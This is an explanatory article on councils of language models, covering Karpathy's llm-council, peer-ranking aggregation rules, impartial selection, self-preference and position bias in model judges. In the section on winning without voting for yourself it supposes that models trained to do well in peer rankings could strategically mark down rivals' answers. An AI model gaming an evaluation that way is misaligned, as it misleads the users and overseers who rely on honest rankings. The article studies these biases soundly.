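# Anonymised peer ranking and chair synthesis in councils of language models

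## How does a council of models answer a question?

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write answers to what users type. Models from different companies often answer the same question differently. In a council of language models, several models, called members, each answer the question separately. Each member then reviews all the answers, with the authors' names removed, and ranks them from best to worst. One model, the chair, reads the answers and the reviews and writes the reply that the user gets. This reply is meant to be better than what any one model would have written alone.

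Programmers and researchers have built several versions of the council. The reference design is llm-council, a small program that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published on GitHub in November 2025. According to VentureBeat, Karpathy wanted to read a book with several models, had AI assistants write nearly all of the code over a weekend, and said he would not support it. Its details matter because researchers have since adapted it for experiments on medical diagnosis and grant review.

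As published, the council has four members, all leading models of late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro is also the chair. Users can change the members or the chair with a small edit to a settings file.

### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks why maple leaves turn red in autumn. (The four answers below are invented. What happens to them is what Karpathy's program does.)

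The program sends the question, word for word, to all four members at the same time. It adds no instructions, and no member sees what another is writing. It also leaves out the earlier conversation, so a follow-up like "and what about beeches?" would reach the members without context. If a model fails to reply, the program continues with the answers it has.

Suppose GPT-5.1 writes a long, fluent answer saying that the green pigment, chlorophyll, breaks down as the days shorten and reveals red that was there all summer. The first part is right, but maples make most of their red pigment in autumn, and only the yellow pigments are in the leaf all summer. Gemini 3 Pro explains the red correctly but leaves out the loss of the green. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains the loss of the green and the appearance of the yellow but doesn't mention the red. Grok 4 gives a short answer with the same mistake as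 GPT-5.1. Together, the four responses contain everything needed for a good answer, but two of them share an error.

In the review stage, the program labels the answers "Response A" to "Response D", pastes all four under the question, and sends the same text to each of the four models. The prompt describes the answers as "responses from different models (anonymized)". Each reviewer must explain what each answer "does well and what it does poorly", then finish with the line "FINAL RANKING:" and a numbered list of labels, best first. Each review is a fresh call with no record of what the model wrote earlier, so the model reviews its own answer along with the others without being told that it is its own.

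One reviewer might notice that A and B contradict each other about when the red pigment forms and, after thinking it over, rank B first. Another might rank A first because it finds A the most complete. Both write out their reasons.

The chair is called last. Its prompt contains the question, the four answers and the four reviews in full, with the instruction to "synthesize all of this information into a single, comprehensive, accurate answer". Karpathy lists three things for the chair to consider: the answers themselves, "the peer rankings and what they reveal about response quality", and any patterns of agreement or disagreement. Ideally, the chair takes the explanation of chlorophyll and yellow from Claude's answer, takes the point that red is made in autumn from Gemini's, and drops the claim that the red was there all along. But it may keep that claim because two answers make it and only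 one contradicts it. The prompt has no rule for how much a high rank should weigh or when one well-argued answer should beat a majority, so that is left to the chair.

That makes nine calls for one reply: four answers, four reviews and a synthesis.

### What each model sees

Several descriptions of the program get the flow of information slightly wrong. Reading the code answers most questions about it, and nearly all of the code can be read in one sitting. *LLM Council*, a blog post that walks through the program, reprints the important parts.

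| Role | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Member | The question | The other answers; earlier conversation |
| Reviewer | The question; all the answers, its own included, under the labels A to D | Model names; any sign of which answer is its own; the other reviews |
| Chair | The question; every answer under its author's name; every review in full under its reviewer's name | The key that links labels to names; the average ranking |
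| User | All of the above, plus the key and the average ranking | |

Each reviewer ranks its own answer along with the others, because no step in the code removes it from the list. Karpathy's description of the project, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), says only that the models "review and rank each other's work", and the README file says that each model receives the others' answers, an account VentureBeat repeated. Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) adapted the program for a test on eye-disease cases, and their paper, *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, confirms that each model evaluated every response, including its own. In a council of four, a quarter of the ranks an answer receives come from the model that wrote it. Karpathy's remark that the models were "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response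 as superior to their own" also makes little sense unless their own answers were among those they ranked.

The README and the code also differ on the criteria. According to the README, reviewers rank the answers for accuracy and insight. Neither word appears in the ranking prompt, so each reviewer applies its own criteria, which could include length or polish. Karpathy's experience suggests that they do, though this is only one reader's impression. VentureBeat reports that the models repeatedly praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful on his book chapters and ranked Claude last, while he found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's more condensed answers.

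The program does not shuffle the answers but labels them in the order of the model list in the settings file. GPT-5.1 is therefore Response A for every reviewer and on every question, Gemini is B, Claude is C and Grok is D (if one fails to answer, those after it move up a letter). This matters because models that judge texts can show a position effect, meaning that their judgement of an answer changes with its place in the list. Shuffling would spread any such effect over all the members, while a fixed order always helps or hurts the same ones. If Karpathy ran the published order, the model his council liked best was also the one it always read first, so his observation is not enough to tell whether the council favoured that model's answers for their content or their position. Swarms' *LLM Council*, a separate implementation modelled on Karpathy's, does shuffle the answers.

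The chair's prompt names the model that wrote each answer and each review. With the default settings the chair is Gemini 3 Pro, so it reads its own earlier answer under its own name, next to three by competitors. The text of the reviews still refers to "Response A" and "Response B", and the program never gives the chair the key that matches these labels to the models. The chair can probably match them up most of the time, because the answers appear in the same order as the labels, and the content of the reviews also helps. For example, a review that criticises Response A for putting the red pigment in the summer leaf can only fit two of the four answers. But the prompt doesn't indicate that the order is the same, and if the chair guesses wrong, it will attach one answer's praise to another. The Swarms version avoids this problem by including the key along with the names.

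After the reviews come in, the program calculates each answer's average position before it calls the chair, but leaves the result out of the chair's prompt. The user sees the average on screen under the heading "Street Cred". *CLAUDE.md*, a file of technical notes for developers, describes the last stage as synthesis "with full context", although the chair does not receive the average. According to the same notes, the program does not save the average or the key with the conversation.

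In the reference design, the rankings can influence the final answer only through the text of the reviews. The chair isn't given the average ranking, so the accuracy of that average doesn't affect the answer. To use a tally, the chair would have to compute one from the four reviews.

The average can also be wrong because the program must extract each ranking from a written review. It looks for the "FINAL RANKING:" line and reads the list below it. If a reviewer omits the line, the program collects every mention of "Response A", "Response B" and so on from the whole review, in order of appearance. If that reviewer discussed the answers from A to D and then ranked D first, the program would record A as first and count each repeated mention as a further place. The user can catch this error because the screen shows the extracted list beneath each review. The error doesn't affect the chair, which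 receives the written reviews.

### Why each stage might help

Asking several models helps when they make different mistakes. If four models each get one question in five wrong, independently of one another, the chance that all four miss a given question is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625. For the other 624, at least one model has the right answer. If the four always fail on the same questions, the chance that all of them are wrong is one in five, and three of the models add cost without adding any right answers. Real councils fall between these extremes, depending on how many of their mistakes are shared errors, which several models make together and so cannot correct in one another.

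Misaghi and colleagues suggest that models from different vendors will expose reasoning errors that a single model might miss. They compare the council to a tumour board, where specialists from different fields discuss a difficult cancer case. Variety can also come from instructions. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, built a council from a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, by giving it five personas, including a Cost Analyst, a Methodological Sceptic and an Impact Champion. They reasoned that one persona may be over-sensitive to the kind of flaw it focuses on and that the others will balance it. Personas direct the model's attention to different things, but all five will lack any fact that the model never learned.

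A correct answer among the candidates is useful only if a reviewer recognises it. The argument for review is that criticising an answer is easier than writing one. A model that would not have thought to ask when a maple makes its red pigment will see the question once two answers disagree on it, and settling that question is easier than producing a whole explanation. This is plausible, and people likewise find it quicker to check a completed crossword than to solve one. However, a reviewer that does not know the fact can judge only by how convincing each answer sounds, and a fluent wrong answer may well sound best.

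A reviewer in a council is a model judge, a language model that scores or ranks texts. Researchers also use model judges outside councils, often to grade the results of experiments that test councils. This is convenient, but it introduces the judges' own biases. The most important bias for a council is self-preference, a model's tendency to judge its own answer more favourably than other judges do. The comparison with other judges is necessary because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. To reduce this bias, Misaghi and colleagues graded their results with models that were not members of any of the councils.

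Hiding the names is the defence against self-preference inside the council, and it also keeps models from deferring to a brand instead of weighing an argument. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three models grade the transcript of a student's oral exam, then read each other's reasoning and may revise their scores. Each model sees the other two only as "Peer 1" and "Peer 2" for this reason. Karpathy's council also hides the names from its reviewers, but its chair sees every name and so could still defer to a brand.

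The chair writes a new answer from several existing ones, a step called synthesis. A method that only selects an existing answer can never do better than the best of them. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025) describes such a method, in which every model scores every answer and the system returns the winner unchanged. In the maple example, no single answer would have been fully satisfactory, because the best one on the red pigment doesn't cover the green. A synthesis can cover both. However, no reviewer has read the new text, whereas a selected answer was written by a member and submitted for review. If the chair introduces a mistake while combining the answers, no later stage can catch it.

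### The same three stages, with other wiring

Small changes to what the chair receives can fundamentally change how a council works. In Karpathy's version, the review is only advisory, because the chair's prompt still includes the full text of an answer that all four reviewers ranked last, and the chair is free to use it.

Misaghi and colleagues made the advice more forceful. Their chair's prompt keeps most of Karpathy's wording but adds direct orders, such as "Use the rankings to weight which insights to prioritize" and "Resolve disagreements by favoring higher-ranked perspectives". They report that the chair also receives the answers without names. In the maple example, these orders would help if the reviewers had ranked Gemini's answer first, but they would favor keeping the mistake if the reviewers had been persuaded by GPT-5.1's fluency. The members' task also changed. Each had to return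 a diagnosis, four alternatives and five steps for managing the case, in a fixed format. The chair had to use the same format so that the graders could not tell its answers from the members'.

Thorne and colleagues put the aggregate ranking into the chair's prompt, whereas Karpathy's program shows it only to the user. Their reviewers judged the reviews of a grant proposal against a summary of it. The chair's prompt, as they print it, has a place for the reviews, the peer rankings and the aggregate ranking but not for the proposal itself, so the chair can weigh opinions but cannot check whether a criticism is true of the proposal.

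*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes a council without peer ranking. An analyst writes an analysis of three candidate answers, and a writer then produces the final text from only the task and that analysis. Separate calls to one model, Grok 4.6, fill both roles. Anything the analyst leaves out can reach the final text only if the writer already knows it. A person who reads the saved analysis can see everything the writer was given besides the task, whereas in Karpathy's design nobody can tell from the reviews alone what the chair used.

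All four are called councils, but a result for one applies to the others only to the extent that they work the same way. For example, an experiment in which the chair was told to follow the rankings is weak evidence about a program whose chair may ignore them.

### History

The parts of the procedure are older than llm-council. Teachers have long had students mark one another's work, and many journals send manuscripts to reviewers without the authors' names. Both forms of peer assessment have had to deal with assessors who favour their friends or themselves. Among language models, LLM-Blender combined ranking and fusion in 2023, with one component comparing candidate answers in pairs and another writing a new answer from the top-ranked ones. In the same year, researchers began to experiment with debate, in which several models read each other's answers and revise their own over a number of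 rounds. Mixture-of-Agents followed in 2024 with layered aggregation, in which each layer of models writes new answers using those of the previous layer, and a single model writes the final answer. Karpathy's llm-council also ranks and fuses answers, but its judges are the same models that wrote them and its chair is an ordinary chat model with a prompt, whereas LLM-Blender used components trained for these tasks. It omits the central step of debate, in which models revise their answers after reading the others.

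## How are the rankings combined, and do they find the better answer?

A program has to combine the rankings from the four reviews into one. Karpathy's chair doesn't receive the combined ranking, but in systems that return the winning answer as the reply, such as the one in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, a counting error can produce the wrong reply.

### Three ways to count

The simplest rule, used in llm-council, is the average rank. The program adds up the positions an answer received and divides by the number of reviewers, and the answer with the lowest average wins.

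The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 1780s, gives each answer points based on its rank. scorio, a software library for ranking models, subtracts each rank from the number of candidates, so with four answers a first place earns three points and a last place none. When n reviewers each rank all m answers, an answer with average rank r gets n × (m − r) points, so Borda and the average rank always produce the same order. They can differ only if a reviewer leaves out an answer. Under Borda, that answer earns no points from that reviewer, while llm-council averages its ranks from the other reviewers.

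Kemeny-Young measures how far apart two rankings are by counting the pairs of answers they put in opposite orders. It chooses the order with the fewest of these disagreements, summed over all the reviewers' rankings. With four answers there are only 24 possible orders, so a program can try them all, but with twelve there are 479 million.

Kemeny-Young and the average rank can pick different winners. Suppose a fifth member joins the council, three reviewers rank the answers A, B, C, D, E, and the other two rank them B, C, D, E, A. Answer A has an average rank of (1 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 2.6, and B has (2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.6, so B wins by average rank. But three of the five reviewers put A above every other answer. Kemeny-Young therefore puts A first, with 8 disagreements compared with 9 for the best order that starts with B.

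Which winner is better depends on why two reviewers put A last. If they did so because A gets the chemistry of maple leaves wrong, the average rank is better, because it counts how far down they put A. If they did so only because of its style, Kemeny-Young is safer, because it gives each reviewer one vote between A and B, whether the reviewer puts A one place below B or four.

*Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* also recounts a theoretical argument for Kemeny-Young. Condorcet treated votes as noisy evidence about a true order, and Peyton Young later showed that Kemeny's rule picks the most likely true order. The argument assumes that all voters are equally good at comparing two candidates and make mistakes independently. It applies only loosely to a council, because the members differ in skill and share errors. The correct order of third and fourth place also matters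 little when a council is used to find one good answer.

In practice, the choice of rule seems to make a modest difference. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six OpenAI and Anthropic models from 2024 rank one another's answers, which were shown in random order and without names. They combined the rankings by several rules and compared the results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. On a set of general questions, the average correlation per question (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.367 for Kemeny-Young, 0.302 for Borda, 0.300 for the average rank and 0.313 for the best single reviewer. Kemeny-Young's lead is small compared with how much its correlations varied between questions (a standard deviation of 0.54).

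### What a self-vote can do

A more basic choice is whether to count the rank a reviewer gives its own answer. In the four invented ballots below, reviewer A wrote answer A, reviewer B wrote answer B, and so on.

| Reviewer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | C | D |
| B | A | C | B | D |
| C | B | A | C | D |
| D | B | A | D | C |

If all the votes count, A wins. If the program leaves out the self-votes, B wins.

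| Answer | Ranks from reviewers A, B, C, D | Average with self-vote | Average without self-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| B | 2, 3, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| C | 3, 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| D | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

Reviewer B contributed more to the upset than reviewer A, which ranked its own answer first. B ranked its own answer third, although its peers ranked it first or second. If either reviewer had put B's answer first and A's second, B would have won even with self-votes counted. Reviewers can therefore distort the result by ranking their own answers too low as well as too high.

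Kemeny-Young has trouble with these ballots too. Two reviewers rank A above B and two rank B above A, so the rule produces a tie for first place. Excluding each reviewer's comparisons of its own answer leaves only C's and D's comparisons of A with B, and both rank B higher.

With n reviewers, an answer's average rank is the sum of its n ranks divided by n. If the answer's author ranks it b places higher, its average improves by b/n. Moving up one place improves the average by 0.25 in a council of four and by 0.08 in a council of twelve. Each answer it overtakes also moves down one place on that ballot, which worsens that answer's average by 1/n, so the gap between the two shifts by (b + 1)/n. Swapping the top two answers on one ballot in a council of four therefore shifts the gap between them by half a place, which is more than the whole gap between A and B above.

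If all members favour themselves equally, most of this bias cancels. Suppose all four privately agree that the order is A, B, C, D, but each puts its own answer first and leaves the rest in order. The average ranks are then 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.25, so A still wins. But the gaps shrink from a full place to half a place, because the member that wrote A couldn't move it any higher, while the member that wrote D moved it up three places. With smaller gaps, one careless ballot could more easily change the winner. The greater danger is unequal bias, where one member favours itself and a rival doesn't.

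Self-votes have changed the winner among real models. On a set of mathematics questions, Gao and colleagues found that the November 2024 version of GPT-4o gave itself an average rank of 2.08, while its peers gave it 2.74. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself lower than its peers did, at 3.22 against 2.55. When the rankings were combined by Kemeny-Young, GPT-4o came first with self-votes included, scoring 2.25 to Claude's 2.37, but Claude came first without them, scoring 2.33 to GPT-4o's 2.51. Leaving out self-votes would also have changed the winner under a plain average of the same ranks.

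Gao and colleagues conclude that aggregation greatly reduces self-preference, which was true for most models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ranked itself 0.90 places better than its peers did on the general questions, but counting its self-votes changed its combined rank by only 0.04. Small shifts still matter when two models are close, as they did on the mathematics questions.

Leaving out self-votes does little harm. Every answer loses one vote, so no member is at an obvious disadvantage, although a model that wrote the best answer can no longer vote for it. In a council of four, each answer is left with only three votes, which are few to base a decision on. The next section covers why models favour their own answers, and how strongly.

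### Winning without voting for yourself

Even when the program ignores self-votes, reviewer A can win by ranking its rival B lower. Suppose A changes its ballot from A, B, C, D to A, C, D, B. Then B's average rank worsens from 1.33 to 2.00, A's stays at 1.67, and A wins. Economists have studied this problem for years as impartial selection. A rule is impartial if nothing a member reports can affect whether that member wins.

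*Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) gives an example of an ordinary vote that fails this test. Everyone in a group nominates one other person for a prize, and the person with the most nominations wins. Suppose everyone gets exactly one nomination, and the tie-break favours Jones. If Jones had nominated someone else, that person would have had two nominations and won. Jones's vote therefore decided whether Jones won, even though Jones could not nominate Jones. Holzman and Moulin credit the idea of impartiality to a 2008 paper by de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman about business partners who divide a profit. Each partner reports on what the others contributed, and that report must not change the partner's own share.

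Impartial rules do exist, but they can produce strange winners. Holzman and Moulin proved that no impartial rule for such a prize can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that anyone nominated by everyone else wins. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with two people who may also decline to vote. Suppose they vote for each other and the rule picks the first. If the second person then withdraws their vote, an impartial rule must still pick the first, because the second person's report may not affect their own chances. The first person now wins with no votes, even though the second has one. Alon and colleagues proved that every impartial rule without an element of chance can fail this way, however many winners it selects, unless it selects everybody.

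One solution is to split the group at random into two halves, let one half vote, and choose the winner from the other. Voters cannot win, so their votes cannot improve their own chances. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) explains that the most popular candidate has a one-half chance of being in the half that can win, and each of that candidate's supporters has the same chance of being in the voting half. On average, the rule therefore counts a quarter of the best candidate's votes, and the winner it picks has at least a quarter of the maximum. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, found a more elaborate random rule that raises the guarantee to half, and proved that no impartial rule can do better. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, extended the approach from choosing winners to ranking the whole group,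 so that no one can influence their own position.

A random split would work poorly for a council of four. On average, it would bar two of the four answers from winning and ignore two of the four ballots, and the best answer would be barred half the time. In their survey of this research, Olckers and Walsh stress that flexibility in the number of prizes is crucial to designing good impartial rules. A chair that draws on several answers has some of that flexibility, unlike a program that returns only one.

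Even a member that isn't trying to promote its own answer might submit an exaggerated ranking to pull the final order towards its own opinion. Eberl and Lederer proved in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* that with four or more alternatives, no rule can prevent this if it treats all voters alike and respects unanimous preferences. The smallest council to which the result applies therefore has four members.

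It is unclear whether language models do any of this. A reviewer in llm-council gets no reward for winning, and its prompt gives it no reason to favour its own answer. But if a company trained its models to do well in peer rankings, training could reward them for marking down competitors. Today the problem is more likely to be accidental. A reviewer that overrates its own answer also moves the others down its list, and they keep those lower ranks when the program deletes the self-vote. In the four invented ballots, reviewer A ranks B second only because it ranks itself first. The program can fix this by renumbering each ballot after removing the reviewer's own answer, which would give B an average of 1.00.

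Moulin observes in *Impartial Peer Evaluation* that groups of experts have to judge one another because nobody outside the group knows enough, and that keeping their reports confidential removes only part of the conflict of interest. A council doesn't have to rely on its own members, so a simpler solution is to ask a fifth model, which wrote none of the answers, to judge them.

### Do peers recognise the stronger models?

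A fair count is of little use if the reviewers can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, January 2026) tested this on 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro (the code still uses the project's earlier name, PeerRank). Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and then scored every answer from 1 to 10. Excluding self-scores, that makes 12 × 420 × 11 = 55,440 judgements.

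The models scored everything three times. In the main round, they saw no names and read the answers in random order. Each of the other two rounds changed one of these conditions, either showing the names or keeping the answers in a fixed order. Comparing the rounds measures how names and order affect the scores.

The models' own questions had no answer key, so the researchers checked the scores against correctness on two existing tests. They used 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K. A model's average score from its peers had a correlation with its accuracy of 0.904 on TruthfulQA and 0.873 on GSM8K. The scores that models gave themselves on TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.538 with accuracy.

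These are strong results for peer judgement, but each correlation rests on just 12 models. On TruthfulQA, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.97 for the peer scores and about −0.05 to 0.85 for the self-scores. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the self-scores. A peer score averages 11 judges, so harsh and generous judges can offset each other. A self-score comes from a single judge, which is different for each model, so a model that is generous to everyone will also get a high self-score. Some of the difference between 0.904 and 0.538 may therefore come from the number of judges rather than from models missing their own mistakes.

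The comparisons on the 420 questions show biases that the average conceals:

- Self: most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, but for several the difference was close to zero or negative.
- Identity: showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.
- Order: in the fixed order, the answer in the first position scored 0.39 points higher than it did in random order. The largest drop for any later position was 0.16 points. Since the same model always stood first, this could partly reflect how that model's answers in particular respond to the change.

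The judges also differed in severity, which is a problem for scores but not for rankings, because every reviewer who ranks four answers gives exactly one first place and one last place. When judges score every answer but their own, a harsh judge lowers every model's average except its own. Harsher judges in the study did tend to have higher peer scores (a correlation of −0.685 between generosity and peer score). But when Margalit and colleagues corrected for severity in two different ways, no model moved more than two places and the top five stayed in the same order, so harshness can't explain much of the ranking. Switching to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, changed the order more, with a rank correlation of 0.755 between the new order and the original.

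### Ranking models is easier than choosing an answer

A council has to decide which of four answers to the user's question is best, and a high correlation across hundreds of questions is weaker evidence that it can do so than it may seem. Suppose model X writes a better answer than model Y on 70% of questions, and a reviewer recognises the better of two answers 70% of the time. The reviewer will prefer X's answer on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. If its mistakes are independent, it has less than a one in a thousand chance of ranking the two models the wrong way round over 420 questions, but it still has a 30% chance of choosing the worse answer on the next question.

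The data from *Agents-as-Peers* are consistent with this. One of the researchers rated individual answers by hand, and for 540 of them the ratings had a correlation of 0.520 with the average peer score, far below the figure of about 0.9 for whole models. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first measures agreement with one person on open questions and the second measures agreement with an answer key. About 90% of the rated answers also got at least 7 out of 10, and answers that differ little in quality are harder to rank.

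Gao and colleagues found a similar gap. The average correlation per question was 0.367 on their general set, but it rose to between 0.71 and 0.94 when they averaged the rankings over whole tests. These correlations measure agreement with Chatbot Arena's overall ranking of the models, so they are less informative about individual answers than they appear. If a weaker model wrote the best answer to a question and the reviewers ranked it first, the correlation would fall.

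A more direct test is to show a judge one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) did this in spring 2026 with 21 model judges and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, whose labels reflect correctness rather than taste. Guessing at random would get half of them right. The weakest judge, Qwen 3 8B, matched the labels 64.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 81.2% and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 96.4%. Good judges can therefore pick the right answer, at least when there are only two to choose from and one of them is right. A council may have more than two answers to rank, and there may be no right one among them. In the maple example, no answer was both correct and complete.

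The gap between the judges is also a reason to doubt that every vote should count equally. *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* tested a way of weighting them. The basic version averages the scores from the council's four members, all small open models. A more elaborate version estimates how each judge tends to err, for instance by giving a 5 where a 4 is right, and corrects for it. It needs no answer key because it infers the errors by comparing the judges' scores over many questions. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the correction raised accuracy from 69.5% to 71.0%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it made almost no difference (77.0% against 76.9%).

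The basic version picks one answer for every question, so its results are evidence about single answers. On TriviaQA, choosing a member at random gave 68.4%, always using the best member gave 75.3%, and the reviewers' choices gave 76.9%, so the reviewers must have picked the right answer on some questions where the best member was wrong. On MATH, the random choice gave 52.2%, the best member 69.3% and the reviewers 69.5%. Always choosing the strongest model would have done almost as well there, so the reviewers may mostly have recognised which model was good at mathematics. That is still useful when nobody knows in advance which member is strongest, and the strongest member was different on these two tests.

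Having several reviewers helped a little. When a single member did all the scoring, the average result over four tests was between 62.1 and 66.4, depending on the member. When all four members scored, it was 67.4.

### When the order changes the winner

Position effects are a particular problem when choosing a single answer, because a small bias can decide between two close answers. Norman and colleagues measured these effects by showing each judge the same two answers in both orders. A judge without a position effect would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, and Claude Opus 4.6 within 0.4. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, so Qwen chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

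So models from the same company can differ widely, and a newer model isn't always less biased. The bias tends to be worse on harder questions. Among 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers was 9% on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary conversations, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, changing a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench.

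Asking the same judge again in the same order doesn't reveal a position effect, because the judge can make the same mistake each time. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position effect, yet it was almost perfectly consistent when given the same pair in the same order (0.992, where 1 is perfect).

Even the order of the options on a scoring form can change which answer wins. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score answers one at a time by choosing from a list of descriptions for the scores 1 to 5. They then ranked the four answers to each question, once using scores from the usual order of descriptions and once using scores averaged over ten different orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of questions, depending on the judge and the data. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference for any place in the list, but its top answer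 still changed on 21% to 38% of questions.

These figures do not measure the effect of shuffling a council's answers, and they may overstate how often a judge's preferred answer changes. With the usual order, a judge gives nearly the same whole number every time, so two of the four answers will often tie. Averaging over ten orders produces fractions, which break ties, so some of the changed winners may be broken ties rather than true reversals. The lesson for a council is that the difference between first and second place is often smaller than the effect of an incidental detail.

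Showing every reviewer the answers in the same order, as llm-council does, is the worst arrangement, because adding reviewers doesn't reduce the bias. If each reviewer ranks the first answer it reads half a place too high, that answer gains half a place in the average, however many reviewers there are. A self-vote, by contrast, loses weight as the council grows. Rotating the answers so that each comes first on one of the four ballots cancels the position bias, but only partly if the reviewers lean in different directions. Some of the judges in Xu and colleagues' study favoured the first option and others the last.

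In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, each judge reads the answers in overlapping groups of three, forwards and then backwards, so every answer gets six scores from every judge. On 200 questions from each of four tests, the average result was 66.8, against 59.7 when the judges scored each answer on its own. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of reversing the order from the effect of letting judges compare answers.

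A method that needs fewer calls may do nearly as well. Xu and colleagues found that telling judges to ignore the order of the options barely changed its effect, but averaging scores over different orders brought them closer to human ratings, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten did, and five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones, so a council could get much of the benefit without extra calls by shuffling the answers separately for each reviewer.

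## Does hiding the models' names stop them favouring their own answers?

Hiding the names removes only one of the reasons a reviewer might favour its own answer. Without a model's name or a label such as "your own answer", the reviewer may still recognise its own style, such as phrases it often uses or the way it lays out a list. Even if it doesn't recognise the answer, it may agree with it because it has the same beliefs and tastes when it reviews as when it wrote.

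In the maple example, if GPT-5.1 still judges as a reviewer that the red pigment is in the leaf all summer, it will rank its own answer above Gemini's, which contradicts that claim. Hiding names doesn't prevent this, because GPT-5.1 would rank the answer the same way if another model had written it. It will probably also favour Grok's answer, which makes the same mistake.

### What a label does on its own

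One of the most detailed measurements of the effect of labels comes from debate rather than ranking. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer a question, showed each copy one other copy's answer, and asked it to answer again. The usual prompt labelled the copy's own earlier answer "your most recent opinion" and the other answer as another agent's. The anonymised prompt labelled them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2", in random order.

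The measurements cover only cases where the two answers differed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which a copy switched to the other's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeated its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because a copy may give a third answer. If conformity is higher than obstinacy, the copies tend to defer.

A copy that defers isn't necessarily biased, since it may have doubted its answer from the start. Choi and colleagues separate the two explanations with a simple model. A copy has a stock of belief in each possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its stock. Reading an answer adds to that answer's stock, and the amount can depend on whether the label says "self" or "peer". This gives:

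conformity − obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight of peer label − weight of self label)] / total stock

The first difference is the belief term and the second is the identity term. Suppose a copy starts with 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in its peer's. If it adds 1 unit for its own answer and 3 for its peer's, it ends with 4 against 5 and will switch to its peer's answer more often than it keeps its own. If it adds 2 units for each, it ends with 5 against 4 and will more often keep its own. Conformity minus obstinacy is +0.11 in the first case and −0.11 in the second, and the labels account for the whole difference between the two cases.

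All the copies are the same model, so neither side should be better informed on average, and the belief term should cancel out over many questions. Choi and colleagues therefore measure the gap between how often a model switches to its peer's answer and how often it keeps its own, and estimate the identity term by subtracting the gap without labels from the gap with them. They tested five open-weight models on four tests, and the labels pushed the models towards their peers in 18 of the 20 cases. Qwen-32B had the largest gap, on medical exam questions. With labels, it switched to its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, a gap of 0.024.

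On the same medical questions, removing the labels also made Qwen-32B abandon a right answer for its peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, while it corrected a wrong answer only 14.9% less often. Even so, anonymising left accuracy largely unchanged on the four tests. Choi and colleagues expected this, because removing a label gives the models no new evidence about which answer is right.

Hiding names could also do harm if the names help a model judge whom to trust. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving copies of Qwen-7B different personas. Without labels, the copies followed both the "Doctor" and the generic "Assistant" a third less often. The two personas were about equally accurate on these medical questions, so the test can't show what would happen with a real expert in the group.

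The labels may explain less of the result than the calculation suggests, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The labelled prompt always puts the copy's own opinion first. Its closing instruction, "Consider these agents' opinions", comes straight after the other agent's answer, so a copy may switch partly because the prompt reads as an instruction to do so. Removing the labels also didn't always close the gap. Llama-8B's gap on the medical questions went from 0.151 to −0.157, which is about as large in the opposite direction. More importantly for a council, these models were deciding whether to change their own answers, and most of them deferred to the other agent. A reviewer has no answer to revise, and the concern is that it will favour its own.

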